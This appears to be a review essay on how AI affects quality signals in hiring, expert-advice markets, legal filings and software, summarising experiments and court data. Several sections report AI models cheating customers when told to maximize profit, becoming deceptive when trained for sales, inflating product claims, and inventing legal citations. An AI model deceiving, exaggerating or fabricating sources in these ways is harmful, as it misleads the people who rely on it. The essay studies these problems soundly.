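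Freelance coding jobs are unusual, and a cover letter for a permanent job has to show more than that the applicant read the post. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, accepted at the *Journal of Labor Economics*) reports an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities. The students had an hour to write a letter for a real entry-level position at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only half could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from each company graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

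ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, and weaker letters improved most. The gains came in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the section on the applicant's motivation, but neither improved significantly. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

Students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to get an interview. But with only 137 students, the result is compatible with anything from 27% lower odds of a better interview rating to more than double the odds. The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models and may have been unusually bad at writing about someone's motivation.

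In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters came from students with ChatGPT. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told them which ones did, the recruiters rated the best human-written letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers. So a good writer would benefit from proving that she wrote without ChatGPT, but she has no easy way to prove it. Using their model, the researchers estimate that the weaker signal reduces total welfare by up to 0.8%, close to Galdin and Silbert's estimate of 1%.

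*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. If skilled applicants benefited much more from AI than unskilled ones, their applications would stand out more than before. In the paper's experiments, however, applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4 to 9%, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Cui and colleagues point out that evaluators in those experiments knew who had used AI, which real employers rarely know.

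### What employers rely on now

Buyers could rely on reviews instead, since a chatbot can't give a worker a history of satisfied customers. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's rank by past reviews became about 5% better at predicting callbacks after the tool arrived, but no better at predicting who got the job.

Over a longer period, employers seem to have turned to price instead. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a rival site, from 2021 to March 2026. It used each worker's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the worker would get, then compared work that AI can do easily, such as translation, with work it can't. After ChatGPT, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation to predicted demand fell by 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed work, while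 the contribution of price rose by 1.1%.

Most of the 7.8% arises because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed work fell by about 7%. The better evidence is that the gap in demand between workers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6% more in the most exposed work, and by 10% more in the final year. Demand also shifted toward cheaper workers, although this was statistically significant only in the final year. The profiles all date from March 2026, so workers who had closed their accounts by then are missing.

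Employers might care less about profiles because they trust them less, or because AI has made workers' output more alike. Siddiq and Zhang favour the second explanation, which they call commoditisation. If it is right, losing the signal of quality matters less because workers differ less. On Freelancer.com, however, workers who spent more time on a proposal were still more likely to earn five stars in 2024, so workers still differed in quality.

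Some claims that are easy to make still help applicants. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, found that recruiters were more likely to invite applicants to interview if they listed AI skills, even without proof. Formal certificates strengthened the effect only in some contexts. The advantage of listing AI skills probably won't last if every applicant starts to do it.

### Trials, tests and interviews

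Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering them the rest, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Freelancer.com already lets employers split payments into stages, so this would be easy to arrange. Galdin and Silbert haven't tested the idea, but their estimates allow a rough calculation.

Suppose an employer pays three random applicants to do the first tenth of a $108 job. If ability follows a bell curve and the trial reveals it perfectly, the best of the three is worth about $44 more to her than a random applicant. The two losing trials cost $21.60. If she spends 20 minutes judging each trial and her time is worth $20 an hour, judging costs another $20, leaving her a gain of about $2. Before ChatGPT, she could have gained about $47 without any trials, ignoring differences in price, by reading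 the dozen or so proposals that employers typically considered and picking the most tailored one.

Trials make more sense for larger jobs. If the job were ten times bigger and ability mattered ten times as much, the same three trials would leave her about $205 better off.

Tests are a cheaper way to screen applicants, but applicants can use AI on those too. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), an interview study of engineering students in India, some students said others used AI to cheat in placement tests, and one thought this was routine. Another said job interviews had become "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". A few students' accounts can't show how common cheating is, but they suggest that employers who lose one signal of ability will demand another that takes more work, some of which falls on honest applicants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that assessments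 prohibiting AI may restore the signal, though someone has to enforce the ban.

Live interviews are harder to fake, and AI may make them much cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment in which 70,000 job applicants spoke to either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. The last two figures are almost equal, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. The experiment compared human and AI interviewers, so it doesn't show how much better an interview is than a cover letter. But an employer with 63 applicants could have software interview all of them, whereas a person might interview only three.

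Cheap interviews would help newcomers most. Even before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site, so they had no record to show once employers stopped giving weight to proposals. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), by Ashlagi and colleagues, models a firm that responds to AI by putting more weight on experience and rejecting inexperienced people who would have been good hires. In the model, adding a fairly cheap assessment between the application and the final decision gives those applicants a chance again.

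## Expert advice: laboratory markets with human and AI sellers

An employer on Freelancer.com eventually finds out whether the code works, but patients and car owners may never learn whether they needed what they paid for. Researchers who study doctors or mechanics also have difficulty finding out what each customer needed. In a laboratory market, the researchers decide what each customer needs, so they can count every time an expert cheats.

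### One round of the game

Most of these experiments use Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model. A customer has a minor or serious problem. She doesn't know which, but an expert can find out by examining her. He can deliver a cheap treatment, which fixes only minor problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both kinds. He posts a price for each treatment before she decides whether to see him. If she sees him, she has to accept the treatment he chooses and pay.

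Dulleck and colleagues turned this into a game for points, which players exchanged for money. The two problems are equally likely, and fixing either is worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and the expensive one costs 6. If the customer stays away, the customer and the expert each get 1.6. Suppose the expert charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, the most common pair of prices in the experiment.

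| Problem | What the expert does | Expert earns | Customer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Minor | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |
| Serious | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| Serious | Cheap treatment, charges 6 (undertreatment) | 4 | −6 |
| Serious | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −8 |

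An honest expert and his customer each earn 3 on average. A selfish expert always delivers the cheap treatment and charges 8, so he earns 6 each time and his customers lose 3 on average. Customers who expect this will come only if his higher price is 3 or less. At 3 he would earn only 1 and would rather not trade, so the market shuts down if everyone is selfish and knows it.

### What liability and verifiability rule out

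In this game, liability requires the expert to deliver a treatment that fixes the problem, which rules out undertreatment but not overcharging. Treatment verifiability requires him to charge for the treatment he delivered, so he can't overcharge, but he can still deliver the wrong treatment. At prices of 6 and 8, he makes 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so a selfish expert would give everyone the cheap one.

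In theory, the right prices solve this. If the seller charges 6 and 10, he makes 4 either way and has no reason to lie. The customer earns 2 on average, which is better than staying away. The model therefore predicts that either liability or treatment verifiability is enough on its own.

Treatment verifiability is much narrower than a check on quality. A client can use a log to verify that a lawyer spent an hour reviewing a chatbot's draft and still not know whether the draft is right.

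### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 undergraduates play 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four customers. They tested every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before in the reputation conditions, and could compare four experts' prices and choose one in the competition conditions.

An honest expert and his customer earn a combined 6 on average, compared with 3.2 if they don't trade, so trade can add 2.8. Efficiency is the share of that 2.8 that the players achieved.

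| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Without any protection, experts undertreated 53% of the customers who had serious problems, and customers earned 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out of the market. Even so, 27% of the experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

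Verifiability failed because experts rarely posted prices at which honesty wouldn't reduce their earnings. Only about 4% of the price pairs had equal profits on both treatments, and about 95% gave experts a reason to undertreat. Even experts who posted equal-profit prices overtreated in 40% of cases. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the expert earns 2 either way, but a customer with a minor problem earns 6 if he treats her honestly and 2 if he overtreats her.

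When customers had no other protection, reputation raised the share who traded from 45% to 63%, but experts undertreated them just as often. A customer with a minor problem gets it fixed whatever the expert does, so a dishonest expert can look good for several rounds. Reputation helped much more in similar experiments with experience goods, where buyers always find out that they got poor quality. We should therefore expect reviews to protect people who buy novels better than people who buy medical advice.

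Competition lowered prices and brought in more customers, but without protection it also raised undertreatment from 53% to 73%. Customers mostly picked the expert with the lowest price for the expensive treatment. They accepted an average price of 5.73 for a treatment that cost 6 to provide, so an honest expert would have lost money on a typical customer with a serious problem.

The experiment's version of liability is stronger than any real one because the software didn't let experts undertreat. This is equivalent to a 100% chance of detection in the seller's choice described at the start. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain why real liability is weaker. Some patients stay ill after the right treatment, and a repaired car may break down a month later for an unrelated reason, so a bad result doesn't prove that the expert cheated. Courts and professional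 bodies punish some bad advice, but only when someone can show that it was bad.

### How often real experts cheat

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also collect field studies, many of which used undercover customers.

| Experts | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss dentists | Sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 of them | 28% recommended treatment |
| Car mechanics | Made undercover visits to garages | More than half of the repairs were unnecessary |
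| Indian insurance agents | Asked for advice on life insurance | As few as 5% recommended a suitable product |
| Austrian computer repairers | Told some shops that insurance would pay | The average bill rose by more than 80%, from about €70 |
| Athens taxi drivers | Told some drivers that an employer would pay | Drivers overcharged 37% of these passengers and 20% of the others |

The first three results probably include honest mistakes. A dentist may believe he sees a cavity, and an insurance agent may not understand the products he sells. The computer and taxi results are better evidence of cheating, because the only thing that changed was who was paying.

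Real customers of doctors and mechanics seem to suffer more from overtreatment than the students did. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons why this may be so in medicine. Doctors often don't set their own prices, and some fees reward the more expensive procedure. Insurance makes patients care less about the bill. Doctors are also unsure of their diagnoses, so one who fears a lawsuit may overtreat to be safe. The laboratory results are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how, or how often, a particular profession cheats.

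Reputation also has a weak effect on sellers' honesty in the field. Mechanics charged an undercover customer 37% less for diagnosis, the part of the bill she could judge, when she said she was new in town and looking for a regular garage than when she said she was leaving, but their repairs were no more honest.

### AI experts told to earn as much as possible

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put AI into the same game. Four experts competed for four customers in a single round, so nobody could build a reputation. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and now several generations old. Some human customers faced human experts, and others faced AI experts instructed to care only about the payoff of the person they played for.

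About 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. The AI cheated whenever cheating was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. Without liability, it gave every customer the cheap treatment, and with liability, it charged everyone the higher price.

The table shows results for the AI that was given only the instructions. Efficiency here is total income as a share of the maximum, so a market with no trade would score 27%, and the figures aren't comparable with those from 2011.

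| | Efficiency, human experts | Efficiency, AI experts | Customers' share of income, human experts | Customers' share of income, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61% | 37% | 70% | 41% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 73% | 56% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 66% | 38% |

When customers had no protection, they were sensibly less likely to approach an AI expert (44% to 50% did, depending on the version) than a human one (66%). Liability removed this difference and made AI experts as efficient as human ones, but the AI's owners kept most of the gain.

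The split of the gain depended heavily on which data the AI had been shown. Erlei gave one version the results of 300 earlier rounds between AI players. Under liability, it charged 6 where the others charged 8, and customers got 69% of the income. Another version saw 300 rounds between humans. Under verifiability, it learned to post prices of 4 and 8, at which sellers lose no money by being honest. It attracted as many customers as the human experts did, but it undertreated every customer with a serious problem.

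### Disclosing the AI's instructions

Erlei also let human experts hand over their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. A large majority did so, and the share was no different when liability protected customers. This is weak evidence against the growth claim, because delegating was free and took one click.

In half of the rounds, experts who delegated could also choose the AI's instructions. They mostly told it to maximize either their own payoff or the combined payoff of expert and customer. About 20% told it to consider only fairness. The table shows efficiency in markets without liability or verifiability.

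| | Customers saw the instructions | Customers didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chose the instructions | 74% | 52% |
| Every AI maximized its expert's payoff | 52% | 51% |

When customers couldn't see the instructions, 53% chose a selfish AI, largely because it had the lowest prices. It charged 5 for the expensive treatment but never delivered it, while an AI told to maximize the total charged 8 and delivered it. Once customers could see the instructions, only 11% chose the selfish AI and 58% chose the one that maximized the total. Disclosure let honest experts prove that they were worth their higher price, which worked like a signal that dishonest sellers couldn't copy.

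In the laboratory, Erlei guaranteed that the disclosed instructions were the true ones, but in a real market a firm could publish a kind-sounding prompt and run a different one. Erlei points out that customers would then learn nothing from any published prompt, and argues for regulation that makes disclosure credible.

Customers who know an AI's true instructions may still predict its behavior poorly. In Erlei's simulations under liability, an AI told to maximize the total payoff overcharged its customers 92% of the time. This was consistent with its instructions, because overcharging moves points from one player to the other without changing the total. Customers also need evidence of how an AI behaves, just as a published accuracy score gives evidence of how often it is right.

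### AI on both sides of the market

Erlei also ran markets in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all eight roles. Every customer approached an expert when there was liability, but none did without it, even when the experts' instructions made them honest.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated this with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. In single rounds without protection, customers again avoided nearly all experts. The exception was experts told to maximize the total payoff, who attracted customers by charging so little that they made no money.

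Erlei and Meub then had the same eight players meet for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and from the fourth round onward almost every customer bought, even though selfish experts still planned to undertreat nearly everyone with a serious problem. The AI customers seemed to look at how low the prices were and ignore whether they gave the expert a reason to cheat. Under verifiability, for example, they turned down experts who charged 5 and 9 and accepted those who charged 4 and 7. Experts gain from undertreating only at the second pair of prices, though in this experiment they cheated at both.

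Reputation had no consistent effect. With selfish experts, four customers earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds when they could recognize the experts and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by never buying anything. Recognizing the experts doesn't help customers who keep returning to one who cheats them. When the experts had no stated goal, customers earned more with reputation ($184) than without it ($103).

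The experts' instructions mattered most. Experts told to be fair or to maximize the total brought the group's income to $340–350 out of a possible $384, compared with roughly $150–320 for other experts. But the experts who maximized the total lost about $60 per group, so no business would keep using them. One model played every part in these simulations, so the results are a reasonable warning about sending an AI to shop for advice on price alone, but they are not evidence of how people would behave.

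### Experts who avoided AI to look skilled

*Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) suggests that reputation can also slow the use of AI. This older experiment studied a simple prediction aid rather than a chatbot, so its result is of historical interest. Skilled experts diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, but customers couldn't tell them apart. An expert could use an algorithm that raised accuracy to 90%, and the customer paid an extra 10 coins per treatment for it.

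Skilled experts were significantly less likely to use the algorithm when customers could recognize them in later rounds. There was no such gap when the option was to improve their own skill by the same amount, or when they would treat customers only once more. The reluctant experts tended to believe that customers would see using the algorithm as a sign of low ability.

Their customers lost very little. At prices of 60 and 100, with honest experts who follow their diagnoses, raising accuracy from 75% to 90% is worth about 10.2 coins to a customer, almost exactly what the algorithm cost her. Raising it from 50% to 90% is worth about 27 coins. A lawyer who refuses to use AI may therefore be signaling competence without hurting her clients much, as long as AI adds little to her work. Her refusal hurts them much more once the AI is much better than she is.

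The experts in Erlei's experiment mostly delegated to AI, but they played a single round with each group of customers and had no reputation to protect. Real professionals usually have one, which is a reason to expect them to adopt AI less readily, or at least less openly, than people in a laboratory.

### Training AI to sell

The AI experts above cheated because the rules of the game rewarded it and their instructions told them to earn money. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to make sales is enough to make it deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated shoppers picked the pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches, and in a second version also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments.

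| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misleading pitches became more common in all four cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful, but only by one to five pitches per thousand. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The Qwen model became more deceptive without selling noticeably more, so the trained pitches' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying. The training did make pitches more persuasive, and in a test with human shoppers, 56% preferred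 the trained Llama model's descriptions to the original model's.

### Sellers that nobody told to lie

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, found a much larger effect without any training. They built a market for data tools, programs that look up facts such as a product's price on Amazon. Ten tools competed on Amazon data and ten on Instagram data. An AI seller wrote each tool's description, and AI buyers chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers knew what their own tool returned, and they were told to get it selected more often, with no mention of honesty. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

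Five models from different companies, all on the market in 2026, acted as sellers. All five inflated their descriptions over 19 rounds of rewriting, four of them mildly. In the final Amazon round, those four made at most 0.8 claims per description that the seller's own evidence contradicted. Buyers did about as well as before, and often slightly better, because longer lists of features helped them identify the good tools.

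The fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 4.7 such claims per description. Its sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions looked alike, and buyers mostly picked whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. The best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%, and many of its buyers went to tools that could answer almost nothing. Tang and several colleagues work at Google, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make this model look bad.

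Tang and colleagues' experiment reproduces Akerlof's market with AI buyers and sellers, except that good sellers couldn't leave. It supports the quality claim for one model in five, so a buyer's protection depended on which model the seller used. Gemini's exaggeration became mild when the researchers added a sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tool returns, and got worse when they told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen. A vendor who wants sales has little reason to add the sentence that reduced exaggeration.

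The experiment also removed most of what protects buyers in a real store. Buyers saw no ratings, sales figures or brand names, and they started every question with no memory of earlier ones. A buyer with a memory would soon drop a tool that never returns a price, because a data tool is an experience good. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish what each tool returned next to what its seller says it returns. That would work well for data tools because a platform can see whether the price came back. A health chatbot's operator can record every answer the chatbot gives, but the record won't show which patients needed the recommended treatment.

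## Court filings and consulting reports: errors punished after delivery

A client who pays for a legal brief usually can't assess its quality, but the judge and the opposing lawyer can, and the opposing lawyer gains by finding mistakes. Fake cases are the easiest mistakes to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that finds the case for any citation a user enters, and software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones.

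The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It does not include fake citations that nobody noticed.

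### Who gets caught

Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions worldwide about AI hallucinations in court filings, about 90% of them from 2025. The database of these decisions had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. They come from dozens of countries, but about two thirds are American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

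Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the American figures:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Fines and other monetary sanctions | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 | 21 |

Some cases of AI errors in court documents involved judges or expert witnesses. For cases involving lawyers, Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers' firms in 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms also handle a lot of ordinary litigation, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless.

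### Why the count rose

American cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 668 in the first seven months of 2026, or about 1,170 a year, roughly a hundredfold increase. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a detector on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The share with AI text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

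An 18-fold rise in AI use would still leave about a sixfold rise unexplained. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Charlotin may have missed many early cases because he only started the database in April 2025.

The 18% figure is uncertain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that detectors often flag people who aren't native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first problem looks small here, since Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. Using a more careful method, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara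 County.

Still, the 18% figure allows a rough estimate of how often AI filings lead to fake-citation cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counted about 38,000 federal civil cases a quarter since ChatGPT came out, excluding prisoners' petitions. If 18% of complaints contain AI text, that is about 27,000 a year. Even if all 1,170 fake-citation cases came from those lawsuits, they would make up only about 4%. The real share must be much lower, because the 1,170 include cases from state courts, which handle far more lawsuits. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

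A filing can also be bad without fake citations. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented people filed 55% more federal cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it. Courts dismissed 61% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 54% of the others. AI may not have made the complaints worse, since people with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot. Shah and Levy found little overall change in how self-represented cases ended.

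### Have sanctions worked?

Each case in the database is one where somebody caught the error, so rising counts don't show that liability failed. The counts have also begun to fall, with Robert reporting 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably grow as decisions reach the database.

Lawyers' share of the cases has stayed about the same, though it should have dropped if sanctions caused the fall, because lawyers, unlike people representing themselves, can lose their licences. Lawyers made up 40% of American cases in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the database again on 12 October, and comparing its totals with Langham's suggests that lawyers account for about 42% of the cases added since July. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better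 AI models, which is consistent with the steady share.

Typical penalties are modest. By Vaquill's count, 27% of the 587 American lawyer cases led to a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 20% led to a professional sanction. Of the 58 monetary sanctions that Langham counts for 2026, 26 were between $1,000 and $5,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026, though courts may still impose more fines.

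The heaviest sanctions are much harsher:

- In Oregon, a federal court ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).
- In June a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months, partly for false statements about his use of AI. Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) extended the suspension to the immigration courts.
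- A Canadian lawyer has to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in the country (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)).
- A British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to check AI-assisted submissions, as Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reports.

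Even the modest penalties should be enough to make a lawyer look up her citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.6% of its case citations wrong, either inventing the case or giving it the wrong name. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one error.

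Suppose a professional sanction costs a lawyer $20,000 in lost work. Using Vaquill's percentages, getting caught then costs her about $4,800 on average. If looking up ten citations takes 20 minutes and her time is worth $150 an hour, the check costs $50. It pays for itself if her chance of getting caught without it is above about 1%.

Hundreds of lawyers have filed AI output without checking it, despite the penalties. Pfefferkorn notes that many didn't realise AI tools could be wrong, and a penalty can't deter someone who thinks there is nothing to check. Ignorance doesn't explain every case, though. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite a made-up case again and then cited more at the end of the next sentence.

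Sanctions also don't repair the damage to the client. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). The convicted client had far more at stake in the appeal than the lawyer did.

### Errors that a lookup misses

A lawyer may cite a real case that doesn't support her point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir 2026) reports this mistake in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database. Finding it requires reading the case carefully. If the lawyer above needs half an hour per case, reading all ten costs $750, which is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is above about 32%. She may well look up every citation but read only a few of the cases.

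AI can do some of the reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked five models to find them. The best, GPT-5 with search tools, found 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, so the share of false alarms would be higher for an honest brief with fewer errors.

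Demir tested whether models reject every option when none is right. The models had to pick from a list the option that stated what a cited case had decided, and in 1,670 questions the right answer was missing. Ordinary language models picked a wrong option 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious of four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the lists that contained the right answer. Accepting a language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations.

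### A consulting report with no opponent

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had paid about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book his colleague had never written. He found other references to work that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

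Deloitte issued a corrected version that October disclosing the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed and that future consulting contracts might include stricter rules on AI. The next month, a local news site found false citations in a report on health workers that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

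In both cases an outsider found the errors, and only because the government had published the report. Checking a report's 140 references would cost about A$4,700 if each took ten minutes of an employee's time at A$200 an hour. A firm that expects to refund A$100,000 if somebody notices a fake reference saves money by checking only when the chance of that is above about 5%. The chance is probably higher than 5% for a published report on a controversial policy, but it may be close to zero for a strategy paper that only the client's managers will see.

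If a contract requires consultants to disclose AI use, the client learns that there is more to check, but somebody still has to check it. The client could hire an outsider to check the references for about 1% of what the Australian report cost. Checking whether the advice is good would cost far more.

### What liability needs

Liability works when someone can detect the error, trace it to a seller and make that seller pay. In the laboratory markets, software did all three automatically. Deloitte was easy to trace and could afford a refund, but detecting the errors took luck.

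Suspension can punish lawyers who can't pay a fine. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four cases that AI had invented, and for other violations. She already owed more than $647,000 in judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A fine would have meant little to her, but the suspension stops her from taking on new clients, a penalty that can't be imposed on sellers of fake reviews.

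The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so the maker of a defective system is liable for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't negligent. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law by that date. In a country that is late, an injured person would generally have to rely on the older national rules, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind.

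The directive makes errors easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it too difficult for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, the court can presume it. That would help someone like the headache patient who knows a treatment failed but can't prove why.

But the directive only covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for a purely financial loss.

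| What goes wrong | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A medical app's AI recommends a dangerous dose, and the patient ends up in hospital | Probably, if the software was defective |
| An AI assistant deletes a family's photos | Probably |
| AI tax software makes a mistake, and a couple has to pay a €5,000 penalty | No, because the loss is only financial |
| An AI-written ebook recommends a poisonous mushroom, and a reader falls ill | No, because the content of an ebook isn't a product |
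| A consulting report cites studies that don't exist | No, because the client isn't an individual and the loss is only financial |

The ebook counts as information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is also information or a defect in the software.

Most bad output in courts and consulting makes people lose money or time, so the directive won't cover it. Victims have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which usually requires them to prove what went wrong. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

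## Software and office work: where checking is cheap

A consulting client may need days to find out whether a report is sound, but a programmer can run a piece of code and see what it does. If a program should add 8% sales tax, she can write a test that gives it a $50 purchase and fails unless the answer is $54. Running the test again takes almost no time or effort, whether a person or an AI wrote the latest version of the program. Big projects run thousands of tests after every change.

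Software is the hardest case for the claim that AI use grew fastest where nobody can check the output, because programmers would then have been among the last to take it up. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), instead expects AI to speed up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test.

### What tests can and can't check

When AI produces more work, people may run out of time to check it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, writes the share of output that gets checked as

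*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κ* × *G*)

where *m* is the share of the checking that machines can do, *G* is the number of items, *κ* is the hours a person needs for each one, and *V* is the hours people have. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and receives 80 items that need an hour each. If machines can do 20% of the checking, 60% of it gets done. If AI then doubles the number of items, that falls to 40%. But if machines can do 90% of the checking, the same doubling lowers the checked share only from 95% to 92.5%.

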